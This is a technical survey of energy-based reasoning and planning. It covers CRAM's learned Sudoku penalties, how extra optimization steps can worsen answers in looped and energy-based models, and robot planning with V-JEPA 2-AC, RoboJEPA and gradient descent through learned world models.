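CRAM learns the penalties from solved puzzles. For Sudoku, let pᵢ(a) be the probability that cell i contains digit a. The energy is

E(p) = (1/β) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log pᵢ(a) + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₐ,ᵦ pᵢ(a) Kᵢⱼ(a, b) pⱼ(b) + Σᵢ Σₐ Bᵢ(a) pᵢ(a),

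where the middle term sums over all pairs of cells and all pairs of digits a and b. The weight Kᵢⱼ(a, b) is the cost of having a in cell i and b in cell j, and Bᵢ(a) is the cost of having a in cell i. The first term lowers the energy of undecided cells, by an amount that depends on β. It vanishes when every cell has a definite digit, and the energy is then simply the sum of the costs of the chosen digits.

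The rules of Sudoku fit this form exactly. Suppose K is 1 when two cells in the same row, column or box contain the same digit, and 0 otherwise. The energy of a filled board is then the number of clashing pairs, so a correct board has energy 0. Each cell can clash with 20 others, so there are 81 × 20 / 2 = 810 pairs of cells that can clash.

CRAM's 263,169 weights all start at zero, and it receives no information about which cells share a row, column or box. In every training run, it learned to penalize equal digits on exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share one, and left all other penalties at zero. People can read the rules of Sudoku from these penalties, which is not possible with the weights of an EBR.

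### Training in 42 milliseconds

CRAM's main training method is pseudolikelihood, which trains the model without running a search. For each cell that the puzzle leaves blank, the method hides that cell in the solved board, turns the energies of the nine possible digits into Boltzmann probabilities, and raises the probability of the correct digit. The normalizing constant is easy to compute because it has only nine terms.

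With all weights at zero, each digit has probability 1/9. In a solved board, every wrong digit for a cell appears in that cell's row, column and box, in at least two different cells. If each clash adds 3 to the energy, a wrong digit has an energy of at least 6 and the correct one has 0, so the correct digit has a probability of at least 98%. Weights between unrelated cells do not help consistently, and a small penalty on all weights brings these weights to zero.

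Training CRAM took 32 weight updates and 42 milliseconds on one data-center GPU, not counting start-up time of less than a second. The trained model solved 99.996% of the test puzzles. Retraining the EBR on the same kind of GPU took 2.8 hours. CRAM reached 98% accuracy with 30 different training puzzles, while the EBR needed 700.

Hoover and colleagues also trained the same energy by unrolling its descent. Backpropagating through all ten steps took about five hours and solved only 48.8% of the puzzles, while backpropagating through just the last step took seconds and solved 99.6%. Since the energy was the same, weights that solve nearly every puzzle existed in both cases, and full unrolling failed to find them.

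To solve a new puzzle, CRAM fills the blank cells at random and then changes one cell at a time, concentrating on cells with unusually high energy. It draws each new digit at random, favoring those with low energy, and this randomness helps it escape spurious minima. Four searches run in parallel and stop when one finds a board whose energy is at most a small tolerance above that of the training solutions. This stopping rule works because all Sudokus have the same rules, so every correct board has an energy near zero. Most learned energies have no fixed value that indicates a correct solution.

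In over 1.2 million test searches, CRAM never stopped at a wrong board, and it reached its computing limit 51 times. Its median computation rose 22-fold from the easiest puzzles to the hardest. The EBR's stopping rule was supposed to make computation increase with difficulty in this way. At the EBR's highest accuracy, CRAM used 282 times less computation than the EBR.

### What high scores on these puzzles mean

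Hoover and colleagues found that an energy with a single weight value, set by hand, solves every Sudoku-Extreme test puzzle, and one with three values solves every maze in Maze-Unique. They caution that a high score shows only that a model "has learned a few pairwise rules between answer cells", not that the method will scale to harder tasks.

CRAM's speed also depends on the form of its energy, which can represent only relations between pairs of cells. Sudoku's rules are all of this kind. The looped models and the EBR have to learn this pairwise structure with a general-purpose network, so they take longer to train partly because their learning problem is harder.

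CRAM's solution to Maze-Unique is even more closely tied to its task. It has 18 weights, which describe how a cell interacts with its immediate neighbors. The search begins with every open cell marked as part of the path and repeatedly removes dead ends until only the route remains. The method solves all 1,000 test mazes, but the route is not the lowest-energy answer, so a perfect search for the lowest energy would give the wrong one. On every maze that Hoover and colleagues used for development, an empty board had lower energy. The method works because descent from its starting point stops at the right local minimum.

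CRAM solves none of the mazes in Maze-Hard, which contain loops, because removing dead ends doesn't determine which way around a loop is shorter. Hoover and colleagues added a hidden layer whose values fall with each step away from the goal, along with weights for the benchmark's preferred directions. The extended model has 29 parameters and solves 99.9% of the test mazes after about half a minute of training. But they designed the layer knowing that the task depended on distance, and they describe learning such hidden quantities without knowing the task in advance as an open problem. The EBR had to learn what to represent in its hidden state from examples alone, so its less impressive score on Maze-Hard may be better evidence of what a learned energy can do than its 99.4% on Sudoku.

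## When lower energy means worse answers: spurious minima and over-optimization

Extra refinement steps helped the Energy-Based Reasoner on Sudoku, but they can also spoil an answer that was already right, as in the earlier example of a bowl with its bottom at 12. A version with two steps of unrolled training shows how hard this is to detect from the energy. The right answer is 1, and the search starts at 0 with step size 0.5. If training arrives at the energy ½(y − 4/3)², each step halves the distance to 4/3.

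| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate y | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| Energy | 0.889 | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Distance from the right answer | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The second step reaches exactly 1, the right answer, so the training loss is zero. Every later step lowers the energy and makes the answer worse. Stopping when the gradient is small does not help, because the gradient at the right answer still has magnitude 0.33. Stopping once it falls below 0.1 gives an answer of 1.25.

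The energy (y − 1)² also gives zero training loss, but its first step lands on 1 and later steps stay there. Small changes to training would favor this energy over the first. If some training runs took three steps, the first energy would miss by 0.17 on those runs and the second would still be exact. Varying the starting point would also favor the second energy, since two steps on the first energy lead from 1 to 1.25.

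Training with more optimization steps per candidate reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a bowl of the same curvature brings the candidate to 1 after N steps, its bottom is at 1/(1 − 0.5ᴺ), which is 2 for one step, 1.33 for two and 1.03 for five.

### A planner that lowered its energy and lost its answers

Johansson (2026), in *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories*, reports a failure of this general kind in a system that searches over hidden states. An encoder turns a problem into a vector h of 64 numbers. A planner adjusts a sequence of eight such vectors, z₁ to z₈, by descending a learned energy, and a decoder produces the answer from z₈. The energy combines measures of how well each vector fits the problem, how well neighboring vectors fit each other, and how far apart neighbors are.

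Johansson tested the system on small 3-SAT formulas with 5 variables and 3 to 10 clauses. Decoding h without planning satisfied about 95% of the clauses. Decoding z₈ after planning satisfied about 56%, although the energy had fallen steadily during planning.

Johansson's main explanation is that the decoder was trained only on encoder outputs, but the planner moved the vectors into regions absent from that training data. Training also didn't tie the energy to correctness. Contrastive training taught the energy network to assign lower energy to reference sequences than to copies with random noise added, without using the decoder's errors. The correlation between energy and clause satisfaction was weak at every planning step. Finally, the states for formulas with different solutions all ended up in one cluster near the origin. This cluster was an attractor, a region that nearby states move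 toward, and it did not correspond to correct assignments.

One proposed fix trains the decoder on the planner's final vectors as well as on h. Another, called anchoring, adds a penalty λ‖z − h‖² that pulls the planner back toward the encoder's output. Johansson wrote code for both and designed six sets of ablations, but deferred the full results to a later version, so there is no published evidence that either fix works.

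This small study has a single author, who notes that the key experiments still need repeating with other random seeds. Every method scored close to zero on the two other tasks, shortest paths and arithmetic, so only the logic task had scores high enough to drop noticeably.

The published figures are also inconsistent. One shows clause satisfaction falling as planning proceeds, and another shows it staying flat for 200 steps while the energy drops. The decoder may have been failing before planning began, which would be a simpler explanation for the flat curve. It reads z₈, which starts as random noise close to zero, because only z₁ starts at the encoder's output.

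The 56% score is odd. A clause with three variables fails for only one of their eight possible settings, so random guessing satisfies about 87.5% of clauses. Either planning made the answers much worse than random guesses, or the score measures something else, such as the share of formulas in which every clause holds. Guessing would score a little under half on that measure. The study illustrates well that falling energy guarantees nothing about the answer, but it is weak evidence that the descent made the answers worse.

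### Four causes and their remedies

Johansson's explanations cover several problems that need different remedies. The table separates four causes, though more than one can affect the same model.

| Why more steps hurt | Typical sign | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Training checked the answer after only one number of steps | Errors appear soon after that number, even on familiar problems | Replay buffers, random schedules |
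| The search enters regions that training never covered | Failures on unusual problems or states, including easy ones | Broader training data, anchoring |
| The search exploits errors in the network | Random starts succeed, but deliberately chosen ones fail | Contrastive negatives, training from random starts |
| Wrong answers sit in true local minima | Different starts end at different answers | Restarts, noise |

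### Training that checks only one number of steps

Two 2019 papers on image models found the two-step problem on a much larger scale. In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues trained an energy contrastively. They generated the wrong answers for training by running a fixed number of Langevin steps, between 5 and 100, from new random noise each time. Such short runs don't sample fairly from the model's distribution, yet the images they produced looked realistic. Nijkamp and colleagues explain that the distribution defined by the energy is an "unreachable target", and that the run moves toward it but stops partway, at images that resemble the data. They therefore kept the short run as their image generator and discarded the energy as a model of the data.

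The energy was steeper when runs were shorter. In a small model of 32 × 32 photographs, the average gradient was 7.78 with 5 steps and 0.49 with 100. The images were also much better with 100 steps, with an FID of 64 compared with 213 for 5 steps.

In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) found that when such a search keeps going, the images become oversaturated and have much lower energy than real photographs. They report the same defect in all earlier models of this type. To remedy it, they continued old runs from one training round to the next instead of restarting from noise, and balanced the Langevin noise against the size of the gradient. The resulting models still produced realistic images after long runs.

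The replay buffer that Du and colleagues used in IREM also continues old runs. It lowered error on shortest paths, but that does not by itself show that answers stay good in longer runs. The image results are better evidence for this, but they are judged mostly by how the pictures look.

More precise evidence for random schedules comes from a looped model, although that model has no energy. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow a finite-state machine, which changes state and emits a symbol each time it reads an input. The network receives the machine's rule table and up to 32 inputs, and runs one loop per input. When the training loss applied only to the last answer after the last loop, the models got every 32-input test problem right at loop 32, but only 60.8% at loop 33 and 22.3% at loop 64.

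The models had computed the intermediate answers correctly and then lost them. Zhou and colleagues showed this by copying the hidden vector for the eighth input from one run into another. For all 237 informative pairs in each of ten models, the second run then followed the first run's correct continuation through all 24 remaining inputs.

Accuracy at loop 64 depended heavily on when training runs ended. It was 30.0% when every run continued for four extra loops, and 85.6% when the number of extra loops varied between zero and eight with the same average. Another version with random endings had 97.9% accuracy. The best result, 99.8%, came from applying the loss to a randomly chosen input's answer rather than always to the last input's. This trains the network to preserve the answers for early inputs until the end of the run.

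Zhou and colleagues also adapted progressive training, an earlier remedy that combines random endings with cutting the error signal between loops. Only one of three models trained this way learned the task, and its accuracy fell to 26.6% by loop 96. When they kept the random endings but didn't cut the error signal, all three models learned the task and kept their answers well, so the benefit came from the random endings.

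A hidden vector may still need updates after its answer becomes readable. Zhou and colleagues froze each vector as soon as its answer became readable, as a program might do to save computation. Accuracy on the last answer fell to between 4% and 6%, even in models that normally kept nearly all their answers. Freezing the vectors four loops later did no harm. Similarly, a maze-solving network from earlier work solved none of 32 mazes when each pixel was frozen as soon as its answer appeared, but solved all of them when each pixel was frozen four iterations later. A stopping rule that handles parts of an answer separately therefore needs some delay.

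The energy-based models fit this pattern. Random step sizes mattered a great deal in the bracket-matching ablation by Gladstone and colleagues but little in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, perhaps because of the convergence loss.

With suitable training, a model can benefit from far more steps than it used in training. Huang and colleagues trained their looped Sudoku solver with at most 16 iterations. On a reduced test set, its accuracy rose from 84.3% at 16 iterations to 90.9% at 64 and 96.1% at 1,024.

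The architecture matters too. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) trained looped networks on chess, Sudoku and running sums of bits, and selected the best designs by their accuracy on harder problems after 500 iterations. Many runs had degraded by then, but runs with some combinations of normalization and learning rate had not.

Labovich attributes part of the difference to where a looped network can come to rest. If the network receives the problem only at the start, then for almost any weights its resting states are isolated points that do not depend on the problem, which can only determine which one the network reaches. If the network receives the problem again at every step, the resting states can change with it. Normalizing the state after each step also helps make them stable. An energy E(x, y) automatically brings the problem into every step, because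 x enters every gradient, and the Energy-Based Reasoner's rescaling of its hidden state resembles the normalization.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models. Those whose hidden states settled stayed stable when run for more loops than in training, while the others became unstable.

### States that training never covered

HRM, the looped model that solves 55% of Sudoku-Extreme, can fail on a puzzle with one blank cell. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu blanked out one row or one cell of completed boards. HRM often found the answer almost immediately, then kept changing its hidden state until the answer was wrong. It kept a stable answer on only about 75% of these puzzles.

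On hard test puzzles, by contrast, HRM did not change an answer once it was correct. Ren and Liu attribute the difference to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles. The error signal also does not pass between stretches of computation, so the network learns to solve a hard puzzle outright in every stretch and gets little practice with nearly finished boards.

Adding a simplified copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blank cells filled in, eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on the hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%. This is good evidence that broader training data can stop a model from moving away from correct answers.

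Johansson's proposal to train the decoder on the planner's outputs is a remedy of the same type, since it extends training to the states the search reaches. Anchoring instead keeps the search inside the region that training already covers, but a search held close to the encoder's output can do little to improve on it. On the logic task, where direct decoding already satisfied 95% of clauses, strong anchoring might restore the score simply by preventing the planner from doing anything. A convincing test of anchoring would need a task where planning improves on direct decoding.

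### Errors that the search exploits

A learned energy is never exactly right. If the network underestimates the energy of some wrong answers, the search may move directly toward them. Image classifiers have a related weakness. Tiny changes to an image can mislead the network when they are designed to, even if random changes of the same size have no effect. Planners that search a learned world model can exploit its prediction errors in the same way.

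*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct test. Equilibrium models are looped networks whose answer is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Anil and colleagues call such a model path independent if it reaches the same state from any start. The update z ← (z + 1)/2 is path independent because z always approaches 1, whereas the result of z ← z + 1 depends on the start and the number of steps.

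To measure path independence, researchers ran a network on two problems, restarted each problem from the other's final state, and checked whether the network returned to its earlier result for that problem. A score of 1 means the old and new final states point in the same direction. The researchers then used an optimizer to search for starting states that would lead the network to a different final state.

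| Network and task | Path-independence score | Accuracy, normal start | Accuracy, worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependent, mazes | 0.32 | 87.1% | 0% |
| Path independent, mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Path dependent, running sums of bits | 0.62 | 66.7% | 0% |
| Path independent, running sums of bits | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

The maze network in the first row seems fairly reliable unless its starting state is chosen to make it fail. This is a severe test, because the optimizer could pick any state, even one very unlike those in normal use. But these networks have no learned energy, and the attack changes where the search begins, so the test doesn't cover how an energy-based search can go wrong by following its own gradient.

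Path-independent networks also improved as they ran longer, while the others got worse once they ran for more steps than in training. To test whether the relationship was causal, Anil and colleagues changed how the networks were trained. Starting half the examples from random states, or varying the number of steps, made networks more path independent and more accurate. Penalizing path independence made them less so on both counts.

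A model can reach the same answer from every start and still be wrong. The bowl with its bottom at 4/3 is perfectly path independent, yet more steps make its answer worse. Anil and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks that fit their training data. Random starts make this condition stricter, because a bowl with its bottom in the wrong place no longer fits the training data.

Contrastive training is the natural remedy for a faulty energy, and it should work best when the wrong answers come from the same kind of search that the model will run later. Results from the image models support this, since continuing old runs during training largely fixed the problem of unrealistic images with low energy. Johansson's contrastive training instead used noisy copies of correct sequences and did not prevent the failure. Johansson suggests changing a state until the decoded answer flips, which would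 produce wrong answers much closer to the boundary between right and wrong.

### Wrong answers in true local minima

Some failures remain even if training covers the right states and the right numbers of steps, because the landscape has a minimum at a wrong answer. This happens with HRM on hard puzzles. On a single puzzle, its error usually drops quickly to a moderate level, stays there for a long time, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never does. Averaging over many puzzles hides this pattern, because the average error falls smoothly with more computation. Ren and Liu found that during the plateau the hidden state often stays near a wrong fixed point. When the same network starts close to the right fixed point, it finishes in one or two passes.

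HRM has no explicit energy, so Ren and Liu scored its answers by counting rule violations. Two 5s in the same row count as one violation, three count as two, and a legal board scores 0. In the example they plotted, the wrong fixed point lay in a shallow local minimum of this count. Between that point and the correct answer, the count rose slightly before falling to 0. They caution that this does not show that HRM minimizes such a quantity.

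More steps may never get a search out of a spurious minimum, but a different start may avoid it. Pushing HRM's hidden state in random directions mostly made it unstable, so Ren and Liu changed the input instead. They relabeled the digits throughout a puzzle, for instance turning every 3 into a 7, which gives the network a new input with an equivalent solution. Running nine relabeled versions and taking a majority vote among the runs that finished raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting among ten copies of the network saved at different points in training gave 64.2% alone. Combining the two methods gave 85.4%, and adding the simplified training puzzles gave 96.9%. This is strong evidence that restarts help on Sudoku, though they require many runs per puzzle.

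Restarts help only if some of them end at the right answer. In the two-step example, every start leads to 4/3, so adding more is useless. Huang and colleagues use this idea to predict when extra computation will improve results. If none of the states where the network settles gives the right answer, neither more steps nor more starts will help. If the network can settle in either right or wrong states, more starts help more than more steps. The same is true if the right state attracts only a narrow range of starts, although extra steps can then help the runs that get close. If the right state attracts almost every start, more steps are enough.

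Training can change which of these situations a model is in. On Maze-Unique, random starting states raised the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' baseline from 44.9% to 68.6%, and adding a little noise to each step raised it to 82.2%, with no extra computation at test time. On Sudoku-Extreme, the same changes raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 86.4%.

Several runs of a model can give different answers, so we need a way to choose among them. In TRM, the looped model that Huang and colleagues started from, picking the run that has settled most can do worse than a majority vote, because some runs settle firmly on wrong answers. Once the model was trained with random starts and noise, picking the most settled run did better than the vote. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, picking the run with the lowest energy found the correct Sudoku solution more often than picking the most settled one, and was nearly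 as accurate as a selector that knew the solution.

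## V-JEPA 2-AC: choosing robot actions by sampling against a learned cost

A robot can also choose its movements by minimizing an energy. The input is the current camera image plus a picture of the goal, and the candidate answer is a sequence of actions. A learned world model predicts the outcome of the actions, and the energy is the distance between that outcome and the goal. The best-known planner of this kind is V-JEPA 2-AC, from Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). It samples many action sequences, keeps the ones with the lowest energy, and samples again around them, rather than using gradient descent.

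### The energy of an action sequence

V-JEPA 2-AC compares images through an encoder, a network that turns each image into a latent state z. This is a 16 × 16 grid of patches with 1,408 numbers for each patch. A second network, the predictor P, takes the latent state, the position and grip of the robot's hand s, and an action, and outputs the next latent state. To predict the result of several actions, the program feeds each prediction back in. If z_g is the encoded goal image, the energy of the actions a₁ to a_T is

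E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. Suppose a latent state had only two numbers and the goal were (3, 1). An action predicted to lead to (2, 1.5) would have energy 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and one predicted to lead to (3, 0.8) would have energy 0.2.

### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

Assran and colleagues first trained the encoder on over a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained a network to predict the encoder's output for the hidden parts. Predicting latent states instead of pixels lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass. But prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every video the same latent state, and every action would then have zero energy. To prevent this, they took the prediction targets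 from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and did not pass the error signal through that copy.

They then froze the encoder, which has about a billion parameters, and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public dataset of people remotely operating a Franka robot arm. Each action is seven numbers that describe how the hand's position, orientation and grip change between two frames. Training used no rewards or task labels and included failed attempts. The loss is the distance between the predicted and actual latent states after one step, plus the same distance after two steps.

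The planner is not used in this training. Unrolled training at least checks the answers that a search finds, but this predictor learns only from actions that people took. If it wrongly predicts that an unusual action reaches the goal, nothing in training raises that action's energy.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method needs only the energy of each candidate. Suppose an action is a single number a and its energy is |a − 4|. The program draws six candidates from a wide Gaussian distribution centered on 0, say −4, −2, 0, 1, 2 and 5. The two with the lowest energy are 2 and 5, so the next distribution uses their mean, 3.5, and their standard deviation, 1.5. If the next six draws are 1.6, 2.5, 3.2, 3.8, 4.6 and 5.5, the best two are 3.8 and 4.6, which give a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If the program stops here, it returns 4.2.

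V-JEPA 2-AC does this for 10 rounds, drawing 800 samples in each round and keeping the best 10. It starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every coordinate and returns the final mean. If the best candidates lie in two separate low-cost regions, their mean can land in a high-cost region between them, just as 0 lies between 2 and −2, the square roots of 4. More rounds usually move the whole distribution into one low-cost region.

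The robot carries out the first action of the plan, takes a new image and plans again. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the same loop as part of the agent design that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. In the robot tests, each plan was only one action long. Assran and colleagues also limited each movement to about 13 cm, because larger ones were rare in the training data.

Replanning makes up for some errors in the energy. In one test the correct action was to move the hand 10 cm sideways, but the energy was lowest at about 5 cm. The direction was right, so repeated short moves still approach the goal. In three reaching tests, the hand got closer with every step and ended within 4 cm of its target.

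### Tests on two robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in the Droid data. They compared it with Octo, a model that outputs actions directly from images. Octo was trained on over a million robot recordings and then on all of Droid. The table gives the average success rate across both labs, with ten trials per task in each lab.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
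|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The second baseline was Cosmos, a video generation model adapted to robot actions and used with the same planning method. It took 4 minutes to choose each action with 80 samples per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800, making V-JEPA 2-AC about 150 times faster per sample. In the one lab where the two were compared, Cosmos reached its target in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Its smaller search may explain some of the difference between its results and V-JEPA 2-AC's.

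The pick-and-place results depended on intermediate goals. With a horizon of one action, the planner can only make moves that lower the energy immediately, but to fetch a cup, the hand may first have to move away from where the final picture shows it. Assran and colleagues therefore added two pictures, one of the hand grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. The program switched between the three goals after fixed numbers of steps. The added pictures may be why success was higher on pick-and-place than on grasping alone, though with so few trials the difference could also be chance.

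The method was also sensitive to camera position. The robot's base is often out of view, so the network has to infer from the image which way each action will move the hand. In tests with random movements of about 5 cm, the actions with the lowest energy were off by 1.6 cm on average. Most of the error was a rotation that grew almost linearly with the camera's angle. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked well. They suggest that a robot could measure the rotation by making random movements and then correct for it, but did not do this in their experiments.

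According to the V-JEPA 2 paper, longer plans are likely to be difficult because prediction errors build up when each prediction depends on the last, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

### RoboJEPA: more data and longer plans

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled up this approach at Meta. They trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot activity from 12 kinds of robot, using a newer version of the encoder. The robot plans five actions ahead, carries out two, and replans. Each round of planning draws 4,096 samples and keeps the best 20. The first plan takes 15 rounds, and each later plan starts from the previous one and takes 10. To keep the search from narrowing too fast, each new spread combines 30% of the best candidates' spread with 70% of the old spread.

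Each round of replanning therefore takes about 200,000 predictions, compared with 8,000 for V-JEPA 2-AC. This takes several seconds when spread over many GPUs, even with the largest model. The table shows success rates on a real Franka arm, with a single picture of the final state as the goal.

| Predictor size | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
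| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Larger predictors clearly helped with grasping and lifting, where smaller ones often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. The trend for pick-and-place was weaker, and with about 30 trials per result, the difference between 31% and 27% means little. These rates are much lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's, but RoboJEPA had no intermediate pictures. π₀.₅, a model that follows written instructions and outputs actions directly, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but never completed the lifting task.

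Planning further ahead also required different training. In a simulated kitchen, the hand had to reach a target behind an obstacle. When the predictors had trained on only two-step rollouts, larger models often did worse than smaller ones. After Zholus and colleagues lengthened the rollouts to ten steps in the last phase of training and added higher-resolution images, performance rose predictably with training compute. Models below 300 million parameters still tended to leave the hand stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle.

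Longer horizons remain hard for the cross-entropy method. On PushT, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block into place, *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) reports that the method's success rate fell from 61.4% at the shortest horizon tested to 2.8% at the longest. These plans ran from start to finish without replanning, which would have corrected some errors.

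### When more samples help

A plan can fail because the search never tried a good action sequence, or because the model gave a bad sequence lower energy than a good one. More samples can fix only the first problem. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by computing the energy of a known solution to each task. If that energy is lower than the energy of every candidate the planner tried, the failure comes from the search; otherwise, it comes from the energy function.

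They tested DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, two models released with *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how encoders, predictors and planners affect this kind of planning. On PushT, the search caused 52 of the two models' 62 failures. On Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks such as opening a door, the energy caused every failure of both models.

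Jia and colleagues repeated the check with other successful plans instead of the known solution, and 49 of 50 Metaworld verdicts stayed the same.

They then quadrupled the number of samples per round. In a separate test, they kept the number of samples the same but replaced 100 of the first 300 with recorded human or scripted movements from similar situations. The table shows how many tasks each version solved completely.

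| Test | Model | Standard search | Four times the samples | Started from recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96 tasks) | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 | 80 |
| PushT (96 tasks) | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 | 79 |
| Metaworld (112 tasks) | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 | 88 |
| Metaworld (112 tasks) | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 | 72 |

A better starting point helped far more than extra samples in all four cases. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with lower energy on 108 of the 112 tasks, but DINO-WM solved no more tasks, and JEPA-WM's gain could be due to chance. Starting from recordings probably worked there because it kept the search near movements whose results the model predicts well.

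Statisticians call the underlying problem the optimizer's curse. Suppose N candidates are equally good and the model's errors about them are independent, with standard deviation σ. The best-looking candidate will look better than it is by roughly σ√(2 ln N), which is 3.7σ for 1,000 candidates and 4.3σ for 10,000. A larger search therefore selects for larger errors unless some candidates are better by a margin that exceeds the errors. In DINO-WM's Metaworld failures, the known solution had a predicted energy of 0.58, although its true distance from the goal was 0. The planner's choices had a lower predicted energy, 0.32, but their true distance was typically more than twice that.

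Gradient-based planners can also gain little from more candidates. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, used five times as many candidates at the lowest level of one such planner, and average success fell from 72% to 70%.

Jia and colleagues also tested V-JEPA 2-AC itself in a simulated kitchen. It solved 80 of 90 short tasks, but a robot that stood still solved 69. When they computed the energy from images of what actually happened, successful movements had lower energy than failed ones 97% of the time. When they used the model's predictions instead, the figure was 38%, which is worse than guessing. In this test, the distance between latent states was a good measure of success, and the problem was the predictor. But the predictor had been trained only on video of real robots, so a simulated kitchen may be unusually hard for it.

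### What a small latent distance can miss

V-JEPA 2-AC combines a hand-written distance formula and search procedure with a learned encoder and predictor. The formula is fixed, but what it measures depends on the learned latent space. Even a perfect predictor would not help if the encoder gave nearly the same latent state to a cup on the table and a cup in the gripper.

The formula also gives every patch equal weight. A cup that covers 4 of the 256 patches contributes directly to less than 2% of the numbers in the sum, so a small mismatch in the rest of the image could outweigh an error in the cup's position. This imbalance may be smaller in practice because each patch's numbers also carry some information about the rest of the image.

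Encoders can fail in this way. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that give different images different latent states but still leave out physical information that planning needs. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) found that when actions change only a small part of the image, the energy can be almost flat, so the cross-entropy method cannot tell better actions from worse ones. A standard model succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials, and adding a training signal for the encoder raised the success rate to about 35%.

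The formula can also measure distance at the wrong time. A planner that looks five actions ahead but carries out only two before replanning scores a state that the robot may never reach. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the state after the last executed action instead fixed planning on PushT and on a navigation task.

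*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) replaces the handwritten distance with a learned cost. Its network receives the actions and a noisy version of the goal's latent state, and tries to remove the noise. The cost of the actions reflects how well it does this. When the noise makes the goal unrecognizable, the network can only predict the average result of the actions, and the cost becomes the usual distance between prediction and goal. With less noise, the cost can also reflect which differences from the prediction are likely. Because the network learns only from recorded actions, a search could still find unusual actions to which it wrongly gives a low cost.

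## Planning by gradient descent through a learned world model

The cross-entropy method uses a world model only to score plans. Because the world model is a neural network, backpropagation can also compute how the score changes with each action, and a planner can improve a plan by descending that gradient. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every action, while sampling generally needs more candidates as the number of actions grows. But early gradient planners did much worse than sampling, and several groups tried to explain and fix this in 2025 and 2026.

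### Differentiating through a rollout

Most of this work starts from *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a world model trained on recorded movements without rewards. A frozen image network, DINOv2, turns each camera image into a latent state, which is a 14 × 14 grid of patches with 384 numbers each. A predictor F with about 19 million parameters then computes the next latent state from recent states and actions. In most tasks, one prediction covers a block of five actions.

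To plan T steps from the current state z₀ to a goal z_g, the program starts with random actions and repeats three operations:

1. It predicts each state from the last, zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ), until it reaches z_T.
2. It computes the cost C = ‖z_T − z_g‖².
3. It updates every action by aₜ ← aₜ − η ∂C/∂aₜ, where η is the step size.

Suppose the state is a single number, each action adds to it, and two actions must take it from 0 to 6. If both actions start at 0, the cost is 36 and its gradient is −12 for each action. One gradient step with η = 0.1 raises both actions to 1.2, which moves the predicted end point to 2.4 and lowers the cost to about 13.

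### Why long plans are hard to optimize

An early action affects the final state only through all the states in between, so by the chain rule its gradient contains a product of matrices:

∂C/∂aₜ = 2(z_T − z_g)ᵀ J_T₋₁ J_T₋₂ ⋯ Jₜ₊₁ ∂F/∂aₜ.

Each J is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one predicted state with respect to the one before it. The gradient grows exponentially with the length of the plan in directions these matrices stretch, and vanishes in directions they shrink.

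Suppose the state has two coordinates, and each step multiplies the first by 1.2 and the second by 0.8 before adding the action. In a 5-step plan, the first action's effect on the final state is multiplied by about 2.1 in the first coordinate and 0.41 in the second. In a 30-step plan, the factors are about 198 and 0.0015.

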